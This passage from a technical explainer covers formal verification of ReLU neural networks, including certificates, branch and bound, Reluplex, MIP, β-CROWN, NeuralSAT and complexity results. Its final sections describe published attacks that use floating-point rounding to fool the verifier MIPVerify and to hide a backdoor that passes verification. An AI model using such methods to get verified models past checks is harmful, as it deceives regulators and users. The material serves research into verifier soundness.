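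The checks are independent, so they can run in any order or at the same time. If the weights of one layer change, the checker only has to repeat that layer's check. Pham and Sun use this to keep a network verified while they retrain it. The checker must also compare φ⁰ with the precondition, because a certificate that starts from a smaller set of inputs proves less than the property.

Proofs about ordinary programs have the same structure. In Hoare logic, the standard system for such proofs, the programmer writes an assertion between every two statements. If the assertion before a statement holds, the assertion after it must hold once the statement has run. Turing's 1949 proof already relied on assertions that a reader could check one by one. Loop assertions are usually the hardest to find because they must remain true however many times the loop runs. A feedforward network has no loops,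 so it needs only one assertion at each layer boundary.

On the running network, the intervals from interval propagation already form a certificate:

| Constraint | Content | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| φ⁰ | x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] | it is the precondition |
| φ¹ | a₁ and a₂ lie in [−2, 2] | each is a sum or difference of two numbers in [−1, 1] |
| φ² | h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2] | ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2] |
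| φ³ | y lies in [0, 4] | y is a sum of two numbers in [0, 2] |

Every local check passes, and φ³ implies y ≤ 4.

### A true bound that fails its local check

If we replace the last interval with [0, 3], the four constraints no longer form a certificate. The new interval is correct, since y never exceeds 2, and linear bounds have already given y ≤ 3 for the same network. But φ² doesn't imply y ≤ 3, because the values h₁ = h₂ = 2 satisfy φ² and give y = 4, even though no input produces these two values together.

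The interval [0, 2] is already exact for each hidden neuron, so it can't be tightened. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). To prove y ≤ 3, the constraint φ² must contain this triangle and exclude every pair with h₁ + h₂ > 3. Separate intervals always describe a rectangle, and the smallest rectangle around the triangle has a corner at (2, 2), where h₁ + h₂ = 4. So no certificate made of separate intervals can prove y ≤ 3, or any other limit below 4.

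The linear-bound proof avoided this problem by substituting back to the inputs, but the verifier loses that advantage once it keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron.

The same holds for larger networks. Each local check requires the next interval to contain the one interval propagation would compute, and widening an interval in one layer never narrows those in the next. Interval propagation therefore gives the narrowest intervals that pass, so a certificate of separate intervals exists only if plain interval propagation can already prove the property. Bounds that DeepPoly or CROWN finds by substitution can all be true and still not form such a certificate. This argument follows from Pham and Sun's definition and the arithmetic above, but they don't make it themselves, and they list DeepPoly and α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that can readily supply certificates.

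An example in their paper shows a mismatch of this kind. After they retrained the ACAS Xu network, the stored interval for the weak-left score was about 0.91 wide, but the interval computed from the new weights and the previous layer's stored intervals was about 3.96 wide. Changing the neuron's constant b shifts the computed interval without narrowing it, so no value of b could make it fit inside the stored one. The same was true of all five scores. Retraining had also changed the weights, which may have caused some of the mismatch, so we can't tell from these widths how much of the excess was there from the start.

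The remedy is to save some of the links between neurons. In the running network, two extra constraints are enough: a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 in φ¹, and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 3 in φ². The checks are then

- from φ⁰ to φ¹: a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2
- from φ¹ to φ²: the upper lines for the two ReLUs give h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/2 + 2, which is at most 3
- from φ² to φ³: y = h₁ + h₂, which is at most 3

The interval [0, 3] now passes. If we consider the signs of a₁ and a₂ together when checking the middle step, we can show that φ¹ also implies h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. A certificate with this constraint proves y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. But as with other multi-neuron constraints, the computation grows steeply with the number of neurons, and the local check itself becomes a small verification problem.

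In principle every true property has a certificate, since φˡ could be the exact set of values that can reach layer l, however complicated. A useful φˡ contains this set and lies within the largest set from which the remaining layers still satisfy the postcondition. Logicians call such a statement a *Craig interpolant*. The first half of an argument implies it, it implies the conclusion, and it mentions only what the two halves share, which here is the values at layer l.

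### Activation patterns

Constraints on neurons can also help to find properties. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) starts from a desired output and looks for conditions inside the network that guarantee it. These conditions are *activation patterns*, which fix some ReLU neurons as on (positive) or off (zero) and leave the others free.

In the running network, the pattern "h₁ off and h₂ off" guarantees y = 0, so it is a sufficient condition for y ≤ 1.5, which does not hold on the whole square. The pattern covers the quarter of the square where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|. Both parts are necessary, because y = 2 at (1, −1), where only h₁ is off, and at (1, 1), where only h₂ is off.

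In a deeper network, a pattern can fix every neuron up to some layer. The network is then linear up to that layer, and the inputs that follow the pattern form a convex region, which is often tiny. A pattern that fixes neurons in only one layer combines many such regions. To find candidates, Gopinath and colleagues run the network on a data set, record which neurons in a layer are on, and train a decision tree to predict the output from this record. Each branch of the tree that leads to a single output is a candidate pattern. It holds on the data, but a verifier still has to prove it for all inputs.

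The researchers tested this on one ACAS Xu network with 384,221 inputs. Learning took about 45 seconds per layer. One pattern for the "clear of conflict" output, at the fifth hidden layer, covered 109,417 of the inputs. Reluplex could not prove this pattern, but within five minutes it proved a stricter version, which may cover fewer inputs. The researchers also proved 3,600 patterns that fix neurons in all the layers up to the fifth, but together these covered only 5,532 inputs.

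Such patterns can suggest specifications that nobody had written down. For example, the network advises "clear of conflict" for a particular distant intruder behind the aircraft, whatever the two speeds are. Domain experts confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

A proved pattern can also serve as an interpolant. To show that precondition A leads to output B, the verifier shows that A implies the pattern, using only the first layers, and that the pattern implies B, using only the rest. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three claims that the network advises clear of conflict throughout a given region:

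| Claim | Reluplex alone | With patterns |
|---|---|---|
| distant intruder, fast aircraft | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| much larger region | no answer in 12 hours | 1 hour, then parallel jobs of up to 2 h 10 min |
| very distant, slow intruder | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 h 30 min |

Only the first proof went through the middle layer as planned, and the pattern it used had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For the other two claims, no single pattern covered all the training inputs in the region. The researchers divided the region by activation pattern and checked the pieces in parallel. This method is closer to case splitting. The times for these two claims are elapsed times, so they don't show whether total computation fell.

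*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into a tool and replaces the verifier Reluplex with Marabou. Its patterns can also set numerical thresholds, such as "neuron 5 is above 2202.6". To make the proof easier, the tool considers only the ranges of inputs and neuron values spanned by the training examples that follow the pattern. If the proof still fails, the tool restricts the neuron values to those of a single example and then does the same for the inputs, at which point the proof is certain to succeed. A "proved" rule can therefore apply to a large region or to only one image, depending on how far the tool had to narrow these ranges.

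On a small digit classifier, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, in the first round. The rule constrains a layer of ten neurons, the same number as there are digits, so little computation remains between that layer and the answer. A rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had excluded six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

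The same paper applies the tool to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and looks for rules that indicate whether CLIP has classified a picture of a car or truck correctly. The researchers tested these rules but did not try to prove them. Both reported rules were right for every training image they covered, as the method requires. On new images, the rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, and the rule for mistakes 36%. A rule that fits all the training data may therefore still be far from a certificate.

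### Proofs that meet at a middle layer

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a framework that splits a network too big for the verifier's memory and gives the verifier one piece at a time. On a 24 GB graphics card, α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, NeuralSAT, ran out of memory on image classifiers with more than nine residual blocks, the repeated units of such networks.

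The method is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which computer scientists have used for large software systems since the 1980s. Write ⟨A, N, G⟩ for the claim that if the input of N meets A, its output meets G. Then

⟨A, N₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, N₂, G⟩ together imply ⟨A, N₂ ∘ N₁, G⟩,

where N₂ ∘ N₁ is the network that runs N₁ first and N₂ second. The constraint I is what N₁ guarantees and N₂ assumes. A certificate applies this rule at every layer. CoVeNN applies it at one or two places and lets a full verifier handle each piece. Within a piece the verifier can keep track of the links between neurons, but I consists of one interval per neuron, so at each cut the links disappear just as they did in the running network.

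The difficulty is to find intervals that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Duong and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small network, of which one neuron at the cut is enough to follow:

- The verifier's first, coarse bound is [−5, 5], which is true but too wide for the second piece.
- A search for extreme values finds outputs only in [−2, 2]. This range is probably too narrow, because the search may have missed some.
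- CoVeNN guesses a range in between, [−3, 3], and asks the verifier to prove it.
- The proof fails, but the verifier's bounds show how far the guess has to be widened, to [−4, 4]. This range is proved, and it is narrow enough for the second piece.

The tests used seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Three were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and four were residual classifiers. The table gives the number of properties proved with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

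| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, coarse intervals only | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

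The 110-layer network has about a million neurons, and cutting it into three pieces was enough for CoVeNN to prove 13 properties. On the smallest residual network, which fits in memory whole, CoVeNN gained nothing. Its overall advantage of nearly seven to one therefore depends heavily on the choice of networks and the size of the graphics card. Refining the intervals helped most on the autoencoders. CoVeNN proved fewer properties in total, 59, when it used α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, partly because that tool lacks some optimisations for a type of layer in the autoencoders. CoVeNN returns only "unsat" or "unknown", so it cannot find a counterexample, and none of the 140 properties is known to be false.

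The same rule applies when the network is one component of a larger system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, which established methods can analyse, from the camera and the network that interprets its images. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) combines a specialised solver's result about the network with a proof about the whole system, written in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks proofs people write in it.

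### Neuron ranges taken from data

All these methods prove that the constraint at the middle layer holds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, instead assume that it holds and monitor it while the network runs. They studied an Audi network that takes camera images and computes the next point a self-driving car should steer towards. The network was too large for a verifier to analyse starting from the pixels. A proof for all possible images would also have failed because of unrealistic ones, since most combinations of pixels are noise that no camera on a road would record.

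The researchers therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest values of each neuron in a layer near the output. They then verified only the last few layers, assuming that these neurons stay within their recorded ranges. In the car, a monitor checks each neuron's value against its range and raises a warning if the value falls outside. The guarantee covers an image only if the monitor raises no warning.

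The running network shows why this condition matters. Suppose h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.7 in all the training data. A verifier can prove from these ranges that y ≤ 1.4, which implies y ≤ 1.5, even though y ≤ 1.5 is false on the square. At the counterexample (1, 0), both hidden values are 1, so the monitor raises a warning. The warning comes only after the input arrives, so the car also needs a safe response to it.

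Intervals alone were often too coarse here as well, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. Which constraints between neurons help depends on the weights. In the running network, h₁ − h₂ can take any value in [−2, 2], which the separate intervals already imply, and only a limit on the sum improves the bound.

The precondition was also hard to state, because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels. Cheng and colleagues trained a second, small network to recognise such roads from the same late-layer neurons, and included it in the verification. They could then prove, under the stated conditions, that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on such roads, and suspected a flaw in the network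 itself.

For other preconditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the recogniser did little better than random guessing, probably because the late layers discard information irrelevant to steering. A recogniser that misses some right-hand bends also weakens the proof, because the verification leaves those images out. If it misses them with probability γ, Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, and only if the network's output is safe on every training image the recogniser missed.

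## How is a definite answer reached when the abstraction is too coarse?

Linear bounds prove that the running network's output never exceeds 3. The claim y ≤ 2 is also true, but the verifier can only answer "unknown", because both hidden neurons are unstable and the straight lines around each ReLU leave too much room. If the verifier knew the signs of the pre-activations a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂, it would not need these lines, since a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. It can therefore go through the possible signs case by case, as in the hand calculation of the maximum:

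| Case | Output | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | 2 |
| a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 | y = x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

Every input in the square belongs to at least one case, so y ≤ 2 holds.

### Branch and bound

A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ such cases, and image classifiers can have tens of thousands of neurons. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose. The general procedure is *branch and bound*:

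1. Compute bounds for the whole input set. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the task in two, one part with a non-negative pre-activation and one with a non-positive one.
3. Compute new bounds for each part, in which the chosen neuron is now linear. Discard a part if the bounds prove the property there, or if no input belongs to it.
4. Search the remaining parts for a real counterexample. If there is none to be found, split again.

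The procedure always ends, because once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each part and a linear program gives an exact answer.

Suppose the verifier splits on a₁ first to prove y ≤ 2. If a₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and the upper line for h₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this part needs no further split. If a₁ ≥ 0, the bound is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the verifier has to split on a₂ as well. The proof then has three parts instead of four.

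In larger networks the saving can be much greater, partly because one split can make other neurons stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier that looks for such neurons after each split. In the paper's small worked example, the first bounds put one pre-activation between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program raised the lower bound to 0, so the verifier never had to split on that neuron.

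A verifier can also cut the input set, for example at x₂ = 0. This suits networks with few inputs, but in this example it never proves y ≤ 2 with DeepPoly-style bounds. Because the pre-activation a₂ is zero at the corner (1, 1), the second neuron is unstable in every rectangle containing that corner, however small, and its upper line raises the bound slightly above 2. Finitely many cuts would be enough to prove the looser claim y ≤ 2.1.

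### Split constraints are assumptions

A split constraint such as a₁ ≥ 0 is an assumption about one neuron, whereas the certificate constraint −2 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2 is proved for every input in the square. The assumption is false for many of these inputs, such as (−1, 0), so any bound that the verifier derives from it holds only for inputs that satisfy it.

A stored proof with splits must therefore include the whole tree of splits and a separate list of constraints for each final part. A checker has to verify each list and make sure the parts cover every case. Together, the parts show that y ≤ 2 over the whole square, but a certificate made of separate intervals still can't prove this.

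### Reluplex and Marabou: splitting as late as possible

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built in 2017, extends the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex assigns a value to every variable and adjusts the values until they satisfy all the constraints. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its pre-activation a and its output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, a). It repairs a mismatch by changing one of the two variables, and splits on the neuron only if repeated repairs fail.

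Suppose that it searches for an input with y ≥ 1.6, which would refute y ≤ 1.5. In simplified form, a run that starts with every variable at 0 could go like this:

- y is too small, so it becomes 1.6. Since y = h₁ + h₂, h₁ also becomes 1.6.
- h₁ no longer matches a₁, which is still 0, so a₁ becomes 1.6.
- Since a₁ = x₁ + x₂, the inputs become x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6.
- These inputs give a₂ = 0.4, so h₂ becomes 0.4 and y becomes 2.

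All the constraints now hold, so (1, 0.6) is a counterexample. The solver found it without splitting. To prove a true property, the solver usually has to split, because it must rule out every case.

Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs of the same neuron. They also tightened the bounds during the search, and after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined the state of all the others. When a part is impossible, the solver traces the contradiction to the splits that caused it. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction comes from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once.

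The researchers compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Four logic solvers answered at most two queries each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three almost immediately and timed out on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison measures how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exists.

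The ten ACAS Xu properties were much harder. Dividing the published totals by the number of networks gives these averages for some of them:

| Property | Result | Average time per network | Average splits per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved on 41 networks | 2 h 40 min | 37,000 |
| 2 | false on 35 networks | 39 min | 8,100 |
| 3 | proved on 42 networks | 11 min | 1,240 |
| 4 | proved on 42 networks | 5 min | 570 |
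| 6 | proved on 1 network | 50 h | 548,000 |
| 8 | false on 1 network | 11 h | 117,000 |

These results were remarkable in 2017, when earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. They would be too slow for today's competition, where, according to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all tasks in one benchmark can total at most six hours. That allows an average of just under two minutes for each of the 186 ACAS Xu tasks, less than any of the averages in the table. Current verifiers run on faster hardware, so not all of the progress since 2017 comes from better algorithms.

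Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also uses abstraction to tighten bounds.

### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach hands the whole task to an existing optimiser. A *mixed-integer program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is a well-known example of its use in verification. The encoding gives each unstable neuron, with pre-activation a in [l, u], one binary variable z, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

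h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uz, h ≤ a − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = a. If z = 0, the first and third force h = 0. A stable neuron needs no binary variable because it is already linear. The optimiser then maximises y, and the property y ≤ 2 holds if the maximum is at most 2.

Optimisers solve such programs by branch and bound. They first let every z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The constraints on h then describe exactly the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. In the running network, with l = −2 and u = 2, the relaxed program can set z₁ = z₂ = 0.75 at the input (1, 0), which allows h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 and y = 3, the same loose bound as before. The optimiser then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem in two, setting the variable to 0 in one part and 1 in the other. Since l and u appear in the constraints,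 tighter bounds on the neurons make the relaxation tighter and leave fewer binary variables. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer program, with bounds from its own bound propagation.

Optimisers also add *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. An example is the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, which proved y ≤ 2 without any split. The relaxed solution at (1, 0) violates it, because there h₁ + h₂ is 3 and x₁ + 1 is 2. The optimiser generally has to search for useful cuts, which takes time that it could spend on splitting. α,β-CROWN includes two cutting-plane methods for neural networks, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

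### β-CROWN: splits inside bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every part takes too long when there are many thousands of parts. Bound propagation is much faster, but its basic form can't make full use of a split. It replaces the chosen ReLU with the correct linear function, then evaluates the final bound over the whole input set, including inputs that violate the split constraint.

Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, correct this with adjustable multipliers. Suppose that the verifier wants a lower limit on y in the part where both neurons of the running network are on. There y = 2x₁. Over the whole square this could be as low as −2, although x₁ is never negative in this part. The verifier can subtract a multiple of each split constraint:

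y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), with β₁ ≥ 0 and β₂ ≥ 0.

The inequality holds throughout the part because both expressions in brackets are non-negative there. The lower bound is still −2 if both multipliers are 0, but if both are 1, all the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact.

Every non-negative choice of β gives a correct bound for the part, so the verifier can improve these multipliers by gradient descent, along with the slopes α of the lower lines. A GPU can do this for many parts at once. Wang and colleagues report that their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs, and that it generally gave tighter bounds than typical linear-program verifiers when it also optimised the intermediate layers' bounds. If the user stops the search early, the bounds found so far are still sound. The β in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN comes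 from this method.

### NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

Branch and bound can repeat work. Suppose a verifier has split on neurons 1 to 8 and finds that one of the resulting parts contains no counterexample. This may follow just from neuron 2 being on and neuron 5 being off. If so, no other part with this combination contains a counterexample either, but a simple search would still check each one separately.

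Solvers for logic puzzles avoid this by *conflict-driven clause learning*. After each failure, the solver works out which choices caused it and stores a *clause* that forbids that combination. NeuralSAT applies this method to networks. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network with two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2]:

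x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1.

The claim is x₅ ≤ 0. The proof takes four steps:

- The first bounds give x₅ ≤ 1, which is too loose, so the verifier assumes that neuron 4 is off.
- The bounds are then x₅ ≤ −1, so this part contains no counterexample. The verifier stores the clause "neuron 4 is on".
- If neuron 4 is on, then x₁ + x₂ > 1. This forces x₃ above 0.5, so neuron 3 is also on and needs no split. The bound is now x₅ ≤ 0.5.
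- With both neurons on, a linear program shows that x₅ > 0 is impossible. The property holds.

The stored clause has been proved, unlike the assumption that produced it, but it applies only to counterexamples. Neuron 4 is off for many inputs, including (0, 0), so a certificate could not claim that the clause holds for every input.

NeuralSAT also restarts periodically. It drops its current assumptions but keeps the clauses it has learned, so it can split on the neurons in a better order. According to its developers, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of properties it could verify on one difficult benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT also did much better than Marabou, which uses abstraction but doesn't learn clauses. VeriStable adds its test for stable neurons to NeuralSAT and examines several parts in parallel, and its developers report that it solved twelve times as many problems.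 They designed one of the benchmarks, so the gain may not be as large on other tasks.

Albarghouthi divides the field into constraint-based verification, which is complete, and abstraction-based verification, which is approximate. The leading complete verifiers now combine the two, using abstraction to get bounds quickly and splits to remove the remaining error.

### How hard is the problem?

All these methods can take exponentially long in the worst case, and complexity theory gives reason to think that every complete method will take very long on some networks. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. This means that the question belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything else in NP. A fast algorithm is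 one that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete question has a fast algorithm. The opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, is *coNP-complete*.

Katz and colleagues showed this by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle asks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a clause with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

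1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one statement in the clause is true and 0 if none is. The output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast complete verifier could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the result but found flaws in the proof. Network inputs can be fractions, and the extra neurons meant to exclude fractions in fact allowed every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange instead require that

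ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0,

which is true only for x = 0 and x = 1. The original proof also used the counterexample itself as the short proof of a "yes", without showing that it can always be written with few enough digits. The repaired version uses a list of which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Given this list, one linear program decides whether a matching counterexample exists. An expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies the missing bound on the digits too.

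This argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. If that number has a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, whatever the number of inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) adds that a network with no nonlinear activations needs only one linear program. However, Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it is also hard for very narrow networks. With a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer, finding a zero of the output is NP-complete, and proving that the output never falls below ½ is coNP-complete. Distinguishing a minimum of zero from one well above zero is also hard, so accepting approximate answers does not remove the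 difficulty.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that checking whether a ReLU network is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else is coNP-complete. Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a physical system is stable, must have this property. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks that feed their output back into their input. With no limit on the number of rounds, even approximating the worst output is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every such network.

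Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, finds that several properties are no harder to verify than an ordinary bound on the output, including monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output) and counterfactual fairness, which are both coNP-complete. Detecting a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger pattern that makes the network misbehave on any input containing it, appears to be harder. The verifier must determine whether there is a trigger that works for every input, and this combination of "there is" and "for every" puts the problem one level above NP, at least when the trigger takes values from a fixed finite list. Under standard assumptions, no method can solve it with a polynomial number of robustness checks.

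Wurm also considers networks whose weights may vary within small ranges, for example because of hardware faults. Searching for a combination of weights and input that produces an unsafe output is then hard even for networks without any ReLU. Each affine step is linear in the unknown inputs when the weights are fixed, but unknown weights make the calculation multiply one unknown by another, so linear programming no longer applies.

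Soltanalian (2026) argues in a technical report, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, that some networks remain hard to verify after a little noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on exactly balanced weights. He encodes 3-SAT puzzles so that the largest output for a solvable puzzle and for a badly unsolvable one differ by an amount proportional to the number of clauses, m. The effect of small random changes to every weight also grows in proportion to m, but at a lower rate, so the chance that they change the answer is at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem concerns the worst choice of network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian says it doesn't show that typical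 trained networks are hard.

### What NP-completeness means in practice

If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every complete verifier will take impractically long on some networks, and faster hardware can only postpone this. The alternative, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes, is to give up completeness and use a polynomial-time relaxation.

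NP-completeness also limits certificates. A counterexample always has a short description, but some true properties probably have only certificates that are very long or very slow to check. Otherwise coNP would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A particular network can be much easier to verify than the worst case suggests. Solvers for logic problems face the same worst case, yet they routinely solve very large industrial problems. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Reluplex proved property 3 with about 1,240 splits per network, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22. It didn't have to check most of the patterns because the bounds had already fixed the neurons or ruled out whole groups of cases.

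Proof time therefore depends more on the number of unstable neurons, which varies with the weights and the size of the input set, than on the total number of neurons, which is a poor guide. It also depends on how far the true output stays from the limit in the property, which is why y ≤ 4 was so much easier to prove than y ≤ 2.

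## Can a verifier's answer be trusted and checked?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but an "unsat" answer provides no input to test, so the user has to trust the algorithm, its implementation and the computer's arithmetic. A published soundness proof usually covers only the algorithm.

### Rounding errors in the verifier

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of a calculation therefore matters. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, although the verifier and the network both round.

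Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these errors into an attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and searched for images that the network misclassifies although MIPVerify has ruled this out. The search has three steps:

- Take an image around which MIPVerify proves robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
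- Use the verifier to find the nearby image on which the correct class wins by the smallest margin.
- Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors tip the real network into the wrong class.

The researchers tried this on 32 images from each data set, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. They found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the image from the middle step, so no random changes were necessary. The Winograd algorithm, a fast but less accurate way to compute convolutions, accounted for 32 of the 82, which was half of the cases that used it. Matrix multiplication on a GPU accounted for only eight. Whether a network with a given set of weights satisfies a proved property can therefore depend on the machine that runs it.

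MIPVerify can only just prove robustness for these images, while an ordinary photograph usually has a larger margin. Incomplete verifiers are partly protected by accident, because their looser bounds prove robustness only when the margin is fairly large. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones.

An attacker who also designs the network can get around this. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that CROWN proves is always off, but whose pre-activation comes as close to zero as possible. The competing class has a constant score of only 0.0000001, but multiplying the scores by ten million afterwards makes them look normal. Verifiers often save time by merging consecutive layers whose ReLUs are always on into one affine step, which rounds differently from the real network's layer-by-layer calculation. Jia and Rinard found inputs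 that changed the classification in all five implementations.

### A hidden switch

Rounding can also make a network appear to behave differently in a verifier than it does when it runs. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a small network around one neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight. The running network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1. The verifier MIPVerify passes the equations to a general-purpose optimiser, which may rearrange them. If the optimiser computes ω + 1 − ω instead, rounding removes the 1 and the neuron appears to be always 0.

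As a result, MIPVerify reported that all inputs belong to one class, although some belong to the other. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of ω and another parameter, with three optimisers, and MIPVerify was wrong every time.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the network, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over a chain of 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, each weight only needs to be about 2. The verifier was still wrong in every test with ω above 2⁵⁴ and in more than 92% of tests with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

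They then attached the switch to a digit classifier as a backdoor. It turns on when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, and in MNIST that pixel is always black. The altered classifier passes verification exactly as the original does, but anyone who knows about the pixel can trigger the behaviour the attacker built in. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

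This matters most if regulators start to require verification. The company that submits a network would then have a motive to deceive the verifier, and would also control how the network runs after approval.

### The gap between the proof and the deployed network

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Its intervals then always contain the exact result, and the attack on MIPVerify fails. But the deployed network doesn't compute the exact result either, because it also rounds.

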